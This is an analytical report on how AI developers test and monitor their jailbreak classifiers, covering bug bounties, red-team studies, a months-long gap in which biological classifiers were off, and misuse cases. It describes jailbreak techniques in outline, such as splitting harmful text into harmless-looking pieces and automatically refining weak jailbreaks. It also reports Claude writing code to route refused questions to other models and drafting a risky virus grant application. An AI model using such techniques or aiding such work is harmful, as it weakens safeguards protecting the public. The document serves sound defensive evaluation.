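A classifier's score on a fixed list of jailbreaks can overstate how well it stops an attacker, who can revise each failed attempt and try again. Suppose a developer's classifier blocks 999 of 1,000 listed jailbreaks, a score of 99.9%. If an attacker eventually finds the one that works, he can use it for all his questions, and the classifier then does nothing to stop him.

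A fixed test measures the average success of old attacks, while an attacker cares about the best attack he can find in the time he has, which can succeed far more often. Developers also tend to train on attacks like the ones in their tests, which improves the score without necessarily making new attacks harder to find.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The designers of most of these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Against two of the defences, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time and an adaptive search more than 95%. They also held a competition with over 500 human participants,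 who succeeded in every scenario they attempted, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none.

Anthropic's classifiers would not necessarily also fail 90% of the time. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power and were not trying to measure how hard each defence was to beat. A safety case about novices depends on that difficulty, because a defence that a team of specialists can beat with a cluster of chips might still stop almost everyone else.

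That result affects how much weight each of Anthropic's tests deserves. Participants in the public challenge were adaptive attackers, who could see what failed and try something else. Their four successes in a week are therefore more informative than the 98.3% in the automated test, even though the classifiers were different.

The same problem affects Anthropic's evidence that it can repair its classifiers quickly. Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts from the first study by date. Training a new classifier on variations of the earlier half cut the success rate of the later half from 11% to 0.53%. Building the classifier took only 30 to 40 minutes, plus an hour or two of evaluation, although deployment could take days. But the people who wrote the later prompts had never faced the new classifier, so the test doesn't measure how long they would take to get past it.

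Companies still report results of this kind. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier for Fable 5 blocked one known jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". This is useful for evaluating the patch, but someone who used the old technique will now look for a different one.

Outside researchers found the same pattern in newer models. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) covers automated attacks on both models using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Both models resisted most of the attacks. Fixed techniques for disguising a request almost always failed, and most successful attacks adapted to the model's responses.

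### Later versions of the classifiers

Anthropic kept testing as it improved its classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems using eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They called a jailbreak "high-risk" if it got passing answers to more than five of the eight.

| System | Test queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Passed on all eight questions | Time needed |
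|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, with separate checks on prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours on average for those four |
| One classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours for that one |
| Two-stage version, in which a cheap filter passes suspicious exchanges to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 33 hours on average for the five |
| Production version, guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 hours for that one |

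Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the production version and found only one high-risk jailbreak. That is a rate of 0.005 per thousand queries, compared with 0.019 for the earlier design.

The production version is probably stronger than the earlier design, but this experiment alone does not establish that, because the apparent improvement of nearly fourfold is based on small numbers. If the production version had been no better, testers would have found about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average in 198,000 queries. Assuming each query is an independent attempt, they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time.

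According to a footnote, expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The zero in the table therefore applies only to the programme's participants, and the same could be true of the result for the production version. Hours of human effort are also becoming a less reliable guide to robustness, because Anthropic's automated red-teaming system can now match the best bounty hunters.

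The evidence on false alarms is much stronger. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the production version flagged 0.05% of requests, whereas the first prototype had refused about 44%. Anthropic has clearly made its classifiers practical to use. The main worry about the move to deployment was that the deployed system would be easier to beat than the tested one, but it doesn't seem to be.

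Anthropic has since extended this kind of testing to hacking. Its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 reported on internal and external red teaming of the model's cybersecurity safeguards. In September, Anthropic wrote that it had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. How reassuring that is depends on how hard people looked for one, as the footnote about the two-stage version illustrates.

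### What government testers found

The UK AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 frontier systems since 2023 and has worked with leading companies on their safeguards as part of that testing. By the end of 2025, it had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested.

This means no developer can claim that its safeguards can't be beaten, and Anthropic has never claimed that. More usefully, the institute compared how much effort it took to get past the biological misuse safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. An expert jailbroke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. The institute expected a novice to need far longer.

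The seven hours that the institute's experts needed are not comparable to the 33 hours that the fastest person needed in Anthropic's public challenge, because the systems and questions were different and the institute's experts do this work professionally. A developer that quotes such a figure should therefore specify who did the testing.

The institute does not name the two systems, so readers can't tell which company's safeguards took seven hours to break. Its results do show that protection is very uneven, even within a single model. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), written by the leader of the institute's red team, puts the time needed to break safeguards at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Developers have spent most of their effort on biology, so a good result there is poor evidence about safeguards in other areas.

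Stronger models do not automatically have better safeguards. The institute found that models' scores on science questions accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in their resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). It attributes the differences mainly to how much work each company puts into its defences.

By 2026, some developers were defending against hacking more seriously. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. That is much longer than 10 minutes, but a professional could still do it in a working day.

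### Comparing companies with the same test

Developers mostly test their own safeguards with their own questions, which makes the safeguards hard to compare. FAR.AI, a research non-profit in California, tried to fix this by running the same attacks on four companies' models in July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined 67 components of known jailbreaks in 1,000 random ways and 500 ways that experts had chosen. They counted a combination as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains.

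| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-guided combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |

More than three quarters of the expert-guided combinations worked on Grok 4.5, and nearly half worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the other two models, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding a universal jailbreak with the same tools would cost more than $14,000, if one exists.

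Timm and colleagues used only fixed attacks, deliberately leaving out methods that adapt to the target's responses, and they describe their test as a minimum standard. Failing it is strong evidence that a model's safeguards are weak, since even an attacker who can't adapt will get through, but passing is much weaker evidence that they are strong. Claude's clean result is therefore compatible with the experts' success against one of Anthropic's earlier classifiers, and OpenAI's clean result is compatible with the British team's success in six hours.

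The results also go out of date quickly. Anthropic released its latest upgrade of Fable on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), less than four months after the test.

Biology was again the best-defended area in at least one of the weaker models. Expert-guided combinations produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 but none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 was at least as vulnerable as Grok 4.3.

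Timm and colleagues worry that an attacker refused by one model will try another. The ASL-3 red-teaming criterion compares Claude with the other tools available, so a rival model that an attacker can jailbreak for $58 also makes the criterion easier for Anthropic to meet.

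## Bug bounties and threat intelligence as continuing evidence

A red-team experiment shows how well safeguards held up over a few weeks. After it ends, attackers keep inventing methods and Anthropic keeps changing its classifiers, so the company also needs to learn about new jailbreaks as they appear. In May 2025, Anthropic listed four ways to do this: more red teaming, a bug bounty that pays outsiders to report jailbreaks, threat intelligence from firms that watch criminal forums, and offline monitoring, in which slower but more powerful classifiers search past conversations.

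### How Anthropic's bounty works

Anthropic runs the bounty through HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with freelance hackers. Approved hackers sign a confidentiality agreement and get free access to a version of Claude with safeguards. They try to make it answer eight harmful biology questions and may not test any others. Software grades how informative the answers are.

In May 2025, Anthropic paid between $1,500 and $26,000 for a jailbreak, depending on how good the answers it elicited were and how many questions it worked on. By February 2026, the company was paying up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak. It still paid for jailbreaks that worked on only some of the questions, to keep people taking part.

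Anthropic explained the original top payment by assuming that a skilled person needs about 50 hours to find a good universal jailbreak:

$26,000 / 50 hours = $520 per hour.

That is excellent pay, but only for people who succeed. If one in 20 people who put in 50 hours finds a universal jailbreak, the average return is $26 an hour, which would not attract many skilled security researchers. The new maximum raises this to $45 an hour. But jailbreaks seem to be getting harder to find. One tester needed 100 hours to beat a later version of the classifiers. If that became typical, even a successful hacker would earn only $450 an hour at the new maximum, less than Anthropic originally intended.

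OpenAI has run its biology bounties more like contests. In July 2025, it offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single jailbreak that got ChatGPT agent to answer ten questions about biology and chemistry. The first team to get all ten answers using several jailbreaks could win $10,000. OpenAI made a similar offer for GPT-5. Entrants had to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement, as they do at Anthropic.

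A prize paid only to the first person to find a universal jailbreak is a cheap way to learn whether one exists, but once someone has won, people have little reason to look for another. Anthropic's bounty provides better continuing evidence because it pays for every new jailbreak and so can show how often people find them.

OpenAI pays more for ordinary security flaws, and its general bug bounty now offers up to $172,000 for exceptional findings (Pogorelec, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, 2026). That programme is more relevant to theft than to jailbreaks, since a serious flaw in a company's software could be an attacker's first step towards the weights.

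### Who and what the bounty misses

Anthropic's bounty averaged more than 100 active hackers a month between May 2025 and February 2026. The company did not define "active", so the figure doesn't show how much testing they did. A hundred hackers would put in 500 hours a month at five hours each, or 5,000 at 50 hours each. The higher total would exceed the hours spent on the whole of Anthropic's first red-team study.

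The participants are also an unusual group. Academics who want to publish and hobbyists who enjoy posting jailbreaks online may refuse to sign the confidentiality agreement. Someone planning an attack would not apply, because Anthropic monitors what bounty hunters do and trains its classifiers on their attempts.

The bounty discourages people from selling jailbreaks cheaply to many buyers. If someone sells a universal jailbreak to 50 people for $1,000 each, any of them could report it to Anthropic to try to claim up to $45,000, and the jailbreak would soon stop working. A person who finds a jailbreak outside the programme might still make more money by selling it privately, but would have to find a few buyers who will keep it secret and charge them a lot. The bounty doesn't discourage an expensive sale to one determined buyer, and it has no effect on an attacker who finds a jailbreak for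 his own use.

Anthropic has said that if universal jailbreaks turn out to be worth more than it pays for them, this "may undermine the efficacy" of its bounty. It watches black markets and the number of active hackers for signs of this. It had named higher payments as one possible response, but did not explain why it raised the maximum to $45,000.

Using only eight fixed questions also limits what the bounty can show, because some questions are much easier to jailbreak than others and a weapons project would involve dozens. Training on the hackers' attempts may also make the classifiers better at blocking these eight questions than at blocking questions outside the programme. The training is still worth doing because the attempts also reveal general weaknesses, but it makes a month with few or no reported jailbreaks less informative.

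The bounty also tests only whether people can bypass classifiers that are turned on. Bounty hunters could not have discovered that the biological classifiers were off for data-labelling contractors, because the classifiers were on in the hunters' test accounts.

The confidentiality agreement is reasonable because it gives Anthropic time to fix a weakness before others can use it. But it also prevents the people who know most about the jailbreaks from telling outsiders how many there were or how serious they were, so readers of a safety case have to accept Anthropic's account of what its bounty found.

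### How much does finding nothing prove?

Suppose there is a chance p that a universal jailbreak exists, and a chance d that the bounty would have found it by now if it did. If the bounty finds nothing, the chance that one exists falls to

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

If a company starts with a 50% estimate that a jailbreak exists and its bounty finds nothing, the estimate falls to about 29% if the bounty had a 60% chance of finding such a jailbreak. With only a 20% chance of finding it, the estimate falls to about 44%, so the lack of reports is very little evidence that the jailbreak doesn't exist.

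| Chance that a universal jailbreak existed | After silence, if the bounty finds 20% | If it finds 60% | If it finds 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44% | 29% | 9% |
| 90% | 88% | 78% | 47% |

The second row is probably more realistic, because by the end of 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested. From that starting point, even a very good bounty that finds nothing leaves it roughly open whether a universal jailbreak exists.

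A lack of bounty reports becomes stronger evidence of security over time if each month's search is independent. Suppose a bounty has a 20% chance each month of finding a jailbreak if one exists. Over six months, it would have about a 74% chance of finding it, so six months without a report would lower an even chance that a jailbreak exists to about 21%. But the months aren't really independent, since many of the same people are trying similar methods on the same questions. If they all overlook a certain kind of attack in January, they will probably overlook it in June.

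Changes to the classifiers can close old gaps and open new ones. Anthropic wrote in February that it had altered its classifiers repeatedly to make them stronger and cheaper. It generally runs a dedicated bounty before deploying a significant change. That is a sensible precaution, but the six quiet months before a change are weaker evidence about the system that replaces it.

Companies sometimes present the absence of reported jailbreaks as stronger evidence than it is. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a new system with the lowest rate of successful attacks of any the company had tested, "with no universal jailbreak yet discovered". The claim may be accurate, but bounty participants had missed the universal jailbreaks that experts outside the programme found in an earlier two-stage version.

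### Watching forums and black markets

Anthropic pays outside firms to search for jailbreaks that people have posted or are trying to sell. The firms also look for leaked API keys, especially those of organisations exempt from the classifiers. They search the deep web, which ordinary search engines don't index, and the dark web, which people can reach only with special software.

As of February 2026, Anthropic still knew of no public universal jailbreak, and the firms had found none in private spaces. Anthropic said it was hard to tell whether none existed there or the firms had failed to get into the places where people might trade them.

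A threat intelligence firm's failure to find a jailbreak is much weaker evidence that none exists if the firm may lack access to the places where jailbreaks are shared. A public jailbreak is by definition easy to find online, so a firm paid to look for one should almost always succeed. If it would notice 95% of the time, finding nothing lowers a 50% probability that a public jailbreak exists to about 5%. Firms are much less likely to notice a jailbreak that three people share in an encrypted chat. If they would notice only 5% of those, finding nothing lowers a 50% probability that one exists to about 49%.

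So the February record is good evidence that nobody could get past Anthropic's classifiers with a quick internet search, but almost no evidence about private jailbreaks.

Anthropic also has its own threat intelligence staff, who investigate misuse of Claude. The cases in their September 2026 report confirm that people try to misuse the model and that Anthropic catches some of them. But investigators need a lead, and a jailbreak that works well may not produce the refusals or blocked answers that would give them one.

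### Why Anthropic gave offline monitoring less emphasis

Offline monitoring could in principle catch a private jailbreak without help from the person using it. A monitor can take longer and use a larger model than the classifier guards, which have to classify each exchange almost instantly and with little compute. In May 2025, Anthropic hoped offline monitoring would let it spot jailbreaks in use and measure how often people discovered new ones. By February 2026, it had given the method less emphasis because the results weren't actionable enough.

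It did not explain further, but the number of conversations is probably part of the reason. Suppose a company handles 100 million exchanges a day, its monitor wrongly flags one in 100,000, and one attacker a month uses a jailbreak to plan a weapon. Staff would have to read about 30,000 false alarms for each real case. Most of the false alarms would come from students and scientists asking about real biology, and those are slow to rule out.

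Reducing offline monitoring still makes it harder for Anthropic to notice an attacker who finds a jailbreak and tells nobody. The other methods miss this attacker because the bounty finds jailbreaks only if someone wants the money, and the outside firms find them only if someone posts or sells them.

Anthropic had also planned a useful test of its monitoring. It knows which bounty accounts contain successful jailbreaks, so it could run the monitor on those accounts and count how many it catches. Anthropic did not give this detection rate in February. If the monitor had caught 90% of those accounts, a month with few detections in ordinary traffic would have been fairly reassuring, provided that attackers used methods like the bounty hunters'.

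### How long repairs take

Finding a jailbreak helps only if the company then fixes it. Anthropic had expected fixes to take 1 to 10 days in many cases, but in February 2026 it reported that they had taken longer than it had hoped. It also reported that it had fixed every jailbreak from its bounty and outside red teaming except the most recent, which it was working on.

It did not say how much longer, and it dropped the estimate of 1 to 10 days. Publishing the median and maximum repair times would not help an attacker and would let readers judge whether the company had missed its estimate by a few days or by months.

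In Anthropic's laboratory test, a quickly retrained classifier cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. A full repair is harder than this result suggests, because the company also has to understand the reported attack, check that the new classifier doesn't block too many harmless questions, and install it everywhere the model runs.

The check on harmless questions may take longest. In the same experiment, the share of ordinary graduate-level biology questions that the classifier wrongly blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Five repairs with the same side effect would raise it to about 36%. Anthropic thought more training examples of harmless advanced biology could solve this, but writing and testing those takes time. A company might reasonably choose a slower repair that annoys fewer customers if nobody else seems to know about the jailbreak.

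The longer a repair takes, the more likely someone else is to find the same private jailbreak, which could then become public. Suppose such a rediscovery happens once every 200 days on average. The chance of one is about 2.5% during a 5-day repair and about 26% during a 60-day repair.

How much a jailbreak matters depends on how much it helps the person using it. Anthropic tested one from an expert red-teamer on 24 people with scientific training but no biology experience, who spent up to 16 hours planning how to acquire a dangerous virus. Those using the jailbroken model did about as well as those with only the internet, even though they were given an extra day because of technical problems. Those using a model without safeguards did significantly better than both groups.

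The trial had only eight people in each group, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit, and Anthropic warned against assuming that all jailbreaks are this poor. But the trial is a more direct test than the bounty's automated grading because it measures what people can do with the answers. Its result supports repairing some jailbreaks less urgently than others.

In 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreak severity, developed with its Glasswing partners. If companies agreed on such a scale, they could publish repair times for each level. A repair time of ten days means little unless readers know whether the jailbreak got the model to answer one question poorly or to answer any question well.

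### Government testers found more

The August 2026 Risk Report contains some evidence about how much Anthropic's own methods miss. In thezvi's reading, the UK AI Security Institute was much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other channels, including the bug bounty. He praised the institute but doubted that even its team was close to the limit of what attackers could find.

This suggests that the bounty's chance of finding a given jailbreak is closer to 20% than to 60%, at least for those that require a lot of skill. The difference may matter less for a lone novice, who probably couldn't find the institute's jailbreaks either, so the bounty hunters' results are better evidence of what a novice could do alone.

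But automated tools could give attackers some of the skill they lack. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes attacks that the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found in their tests. In one kind, the testers split harmful text into pieces that looked harmless in a wider context. They also built an automated system that refined a fairly weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

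That result should change how a company treats partial successes on its bounty. A jailbreak that works on three of the eight questions earns its finder a smaller payment, and the company may not hurry to fix it. But an attacker with a similar automated system could use the partial jailbreak as a starting point.

Anthropic could use the government results to estimate what share of universal jailbreaks its bounty finds. If the institute found ten in a year and bounty hunters independently found two of them, the estimate would be about 20%. The true rate for other jailbreaks would probably be lower, because both groups are more likely to find the easy ones. Anthropic presumably has both lists and could publish the size of the overlap without revealing how any of the jailbreaks work.

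The same comparison will be useful for Anthropic's internal red team, which the company wants to become better at finding jailbreaks than all its bounty participants combined. Anthropic's automated system has already matched or beaten their best submissions. If Anthropic fixes most weaknesses before bounty hunters see the model, the bounty will produce few reports whether few jailbreaks remain or many remain that neither group can find.

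## Safeguard failures found after deployment

In the largest known failure of Anthropic's misuse safeguards, its biological classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where outside contractors write prompts and rate Claude's answers to help train it. The failure lasted from May 2025, when the company activated ASL-3, until April 2026. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access during that time and generated around 133 million exchanges.

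### How the classifiers came to be off

The contractors' traffic carried a flag that Anthropic had intended only for internal use. The flag turned off blocking, which can make sense for a few Anthropic researchers who need to study dangerous answers. It also turned off logging of what the classifiers would have blocked, so reviewers received no warnings. The only way to learn later what people had asked was to go back to the raw transcripts.

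Anthropic's argument for its safeguards relies on layers, in which monitoring is meant to catch what blocking misses, but in this case one setting removed both. Anyone who checked the monitoring data would have seen no flags from these platforms and might have concluded that nobody was misusing them.

But a working classifier always raises some false alarms, so a count of zero should have looked suspicious. Anthropic's production classifiers flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and at that rate the contractors' traffic would have produced about 200 flags a day. An automatic alert for any busy platform with no flags would probably have exposed the problem within a week. Sending a few forbidden test questions through the contractors' platforms, as Anthropic was already doing on three cloud platforms by February 2026, would probably have done the same.

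Neither The Next Web nor ai.rud.is explains how Anthropic noticed the gap. The gap ended in April 2026, the same month that an outside tip led the company to investigate how a few contractors had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview. That investigation may have exposed both the gap and the contractors' access.

### Could an attacker have used it?

Anthropic admitted that many of the vendors responsible for vetting the contractors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", the less capable of the attackers it plans for. It added that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job at a vendor, for example as a red-teamer. The vast majority of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with Claude rather than just rating a fixed set of answers.

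It is still unlikely that anyone did this. Righetti's highest estimate was that three in 10 million people would try to make a virus in a given year. If the contractors were no different from other people, there was about a 1.5% chance that any of the 50,000 would try in a year. An attacker would also have had to discover that the classifiers were off and be willing to ask questions on a platform that exists to collect transcripts for Anthropic.

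The gap was probably harmless, mostly because very few people want to build biological weapons. That would have been true even if Anthropic had never built classifiers, so the lack of harm is not evidence that its safeguards work.

### What Anthropic's review covered

Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search the stored transcripts for harmful biological content, covering every message people sent during the eleven months. According to The Next Web, the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and another 378 came from red-teaming exercises.

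Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a few conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning the information could help with either medicine or weapons.

This is decent evidence that no contractor openly asked Claude for help with a weapon. It is weaker evidence about the red-teaming transcripts, because Anthropic itself had said an attacker might take a red-teaming job, where asking dangerous questions would look like normal work. If five of the 378 transcripts had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all five about two-thirds of the time. A few people could have read all 378 in a few days.

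Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But a contractor could have had a short conversation every day for months. The average contractor had 2,660 exchanges, which could still include the "dozens of queries" that Anthropic thinks a novice would need, even if nearly all of them were about other topics. A more relevant check would group the transcripts by contractor and look for people who kept returning to the same dangerous topic.

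Anthropic could also measure how much Sonnet 5 missed. It presumably knows which red-teaming exercises included questions about dangerous biology, so it could count how many of those transcripts Sonnet 5 flagged. If Sonnet 5 flagged nearly all of them, finding so little elsewhere would be much more reassuring.

### The February rating and the tests behind it

Anthropic published its February 2026 Risk Report while the classifiers were still off. It rated the risk that its models would help people make known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as very low. In August it wrote that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and raised the earlier rating to low.

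Anthropic made the change even though it thought the gap had done no harm. Its main worry was that the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us". This seems right to thezvi, who was also troubled by how long such mistakes last and how widely they spread. If gaps like this typically take eleven months to find, most of those that opened in early 2026 would still have been open when Anthropic published its August report. One case can't establish what is typical, but it rules out much confidence that the company would notice such a gap quickly.

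The gap also affects how much the tests of the classifiers can prove. For any dangerous request,

P(a classifier stops it) = P(it reaches a classifier) × P(the classifier blocks it).

Red-team experiments, bug bounties and automated tests measure only how often the classifier blocks the dangerous requests that reach it. If 95% of dangerous requests reach a classifier that blocks 98% of them, the company stops about 93% overall. Making the classifier perfect would raise this to 95%, while sending every request through the existing classifier would raise it to 98%. If an attacker knows about an unguarded route, none of their requests reach the classifier, so its strength doesn't matter.

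Thezvi suspects that many successful attackers would go around Claude's classifiers instead of finding a jailbreak. Anthropic had focused mainly on preventing universal jailbreaks.

### Biological misuse that Anthropic caught

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic did not assert that any of them intended harm. They were also professionals, whereas the ASL-3 misuse claim is about people with basic technical backgrounds. The cases are therefore a poor test of that claim, but they show what happens when the safeguards are on.

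In May 2026, Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that could make it spread more easily and evade immunity. The work was to take place at a military research institute. Although the classifiers had blocked every related exchange, the combination of the proposed changes and the military setting worried Anthropic's staff enough to investigate further.

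A platform gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. When Claude refused a request, the platform sent it to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts and alerted other AI companies and governments, but the operator returned within days.

This case shows why the missing record on the contractors' platforms mattered. Blocking the request only withheld help once, but the flag led Anthropic to the whole operation. If a contractor had sent the same request a few months earlier, the model alone would have answered or refused it, and Anthropic's investigators would not have received a flag.

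The chikungunya case also shows that a ban can do little to stop an organised group. The platform's users kept reaching Claude through services that store no data, and Claude helped edit some of their later research. It also wrote much of the code for sending sensitive questions elsewhere, because the developer described the task as fixing excessive refusals.

Another researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, exchanging thousands of messages, all with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic puts both among its weakest models and said that the classifiers on its stronger models had forced the researcher to use them. It also said that the help was mostly "clerical", although it included designing studies.

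ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that its 2025 models had looser safeguards because they could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology. Anthropic is probably right that the models' lack of ability limited the harm. But small models improve too, so this protection will last only if Anthropic adds stronger safeguards to each one before it becomes useful for such work.

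The most worrying case for the classifiers involved Claude Opus 5, a much newer model. A customer of an unauthorised reseller used it to write an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes the smallpox virus. Opus 5 supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design, the dosing and the statistics in about an hour. The classifiers were on but did not block the work, because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. But knowing which genes help a virus evade the immune system is just as useful for strengthening the virus.

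Opus 5 took an hour to do planning that might take a scientist weeks. This weakens Anthropic's argument that short sessions are of limited use, at least for people who already have a laboratory and know how to use it. However, getting from a grant application to a weapon would take much more work, and blocking all research of this kind would stop a lot of valuable medical work.

The other two cases involved toxins and venoms, which can't spread from person to person. One researcher was redesigning toxins for a national programme and asked Claude to keep their identities vague in progress reports. The other was building a system to optimise molecules that cause paralysis or relieve pain.

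All five cases involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic found only one instance of misuse of its stronger Fable and Mythos models, a campaign to copy a model's abilities. This is only mildly reassuring, since Fable 5 had been public for less than three months by the end of August and Mythos was available only to selected partners.

### What other developers have disclosed

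The Next Web reported that, as of mid-August 2026, no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Anthropic wrote in September that, to its knowledge, no other private company had publicly shared evidence that people might be using its products to develop biological weapons.

OpenAI and xAI have admitted lapses in other areas after outsiders found them. In April 2025, after journalists tested ChatGPT, OpenAI confirmed that a bug had let it write erotica for users registered as under 18. In January 2026, xAI's Grok account acknowledged "lapses in safeguards" after people used Grok to make sexualised images of minors. Users could see both of these failures. A missing biological classifier on a contractors' platform is much harder for outsiders to spot, so the public will usually learn about it only if the developer chooses to disclose it.

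The lack of similar disclosures from OpenAI, Google and xAI is therefore very weak evidence that they have had no similar gaps. They may have looked and found none, not looked, or decided not to publish what they found. Anthropic said it disclosed its failures partly to encourage other developers to check for the same problem. Those developers could start by sending a few test questions their safeguards should block through every platform that gives access to their models, including the ones their contractors use, and publishing how many got through.

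## Outside reviews of developers' security and safeguard decisions

Most of what the public knows about the contractor failure comes from Anthropic, which investigated the failure and decided how much it mattered. Anthropic had also originally decided that its defences met the ASL-3 standard. Outsiders have checked parts of this work, with very different amounts of access.

| Reviewers | What they see | What they are best placed to check |
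|---|---|---|
| Critics and rating groups | Published documents | Whether the argument makes sense and the company kept its promises |
| Contracted reviewers, mainly METR | Unredacted reports and some internal evidence | Whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion |
| Government institutes in the UK and US | The models, sometimes with safeguards off | Whether skilled people can get past the safeguards |

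### Critics who read the published documents

Two non-profits graded developers in July 2025, two months after Anthropic activated ASL-3. In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of experts gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. SaferAI rated their risk management at 35%, 33% and 20%, respectively. Google DeepMind replied that its safety work went well beyond what the ratings captured.

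That reply is somewhat persuasive. Both groups graded whole safety programmes, largely from what companies had published, so a company with mediocre defences and thorough documents could outscore a well-defended company that publishes little. The grades are therefore weak evidence of which company's weights are harder to steal.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the website AI Lab Watch, argued in June 2025 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly failed to explain how their test results supported their conclusions about what their models couldn't do. Anthropic had partly avoided this problem by activating ASL-3 without deciding whether Claude Opus 4 needed it. But it still relied on such tests to conclude that the model did not need ASL-4.

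Other critics check whether companies keep their promises. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking an international pledge on transparency, because Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing details of its safety tests. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that outsiders, including the UK AI Security Institute, had tested the model.

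Anthropic faced a similar accusation over Claude Mythos Preview. Its policy required it to publish a discussion of the added risk when it publicly deployed a significantly more capable model. It published one on 7 April 2026, the day it announced the model, but some partners had already been using Mythos Preview for weeks. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that this early access probably counted as public deployment, a term the policy did not define.

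The policy also set a 30-day deadline for discussing internal models that posed significant additional risks. Anthropic had begun using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February, 42 days before it published its discussion of the model. But the 30 days started only when Anthropic determined that a model was in scope, and the policy set no deadline for that determination. The post could not establish whether Anthropic had missed the 30-day deadline. In May, Anthropic revised its approach to updates about individual models.

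The same May revision changed a more important rule, Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The threshold had covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors. According to The Next Web, it now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic's models might well have met the old threshold, since the company wrote in August that they might give the relevant actors significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold.

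Anthropic said it changed the wording to better track the threat it is worried about. The blogger thezvi thought a model substituting for experts was a reasonable main scenario, but worried about ignoring other ways a model could help. He expects developers to rewrite a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and would prefer them to accept some disadvantage to honour it. He also said he had been wrong to be sceptical of Risk Reports, because Anthropic disclosed a great deal in the August report that it could have kept quiet.

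These critics can catch a missed deadline or a weakened promise, as they did with the amendment on insiders and the weights' exposure to cloud hosts. But they can't tell whether a defence works, and they can more easily catch a company that makes precise promises than one that makes vague ones.

### What METR saw

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has had much more access. When it reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage by the company's models, it read both the redacted and unredacted drafts and obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation (METR, 2025). In March 2026, it reviewed the unredacted version of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, and then a revised version that Anthropic sent it (METR, 2026).

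METR (2026) was more critical of the February 2026 Risk Report, finding that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists the evidence METR had seen, including five redacted passages, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report as a result of the exchange.

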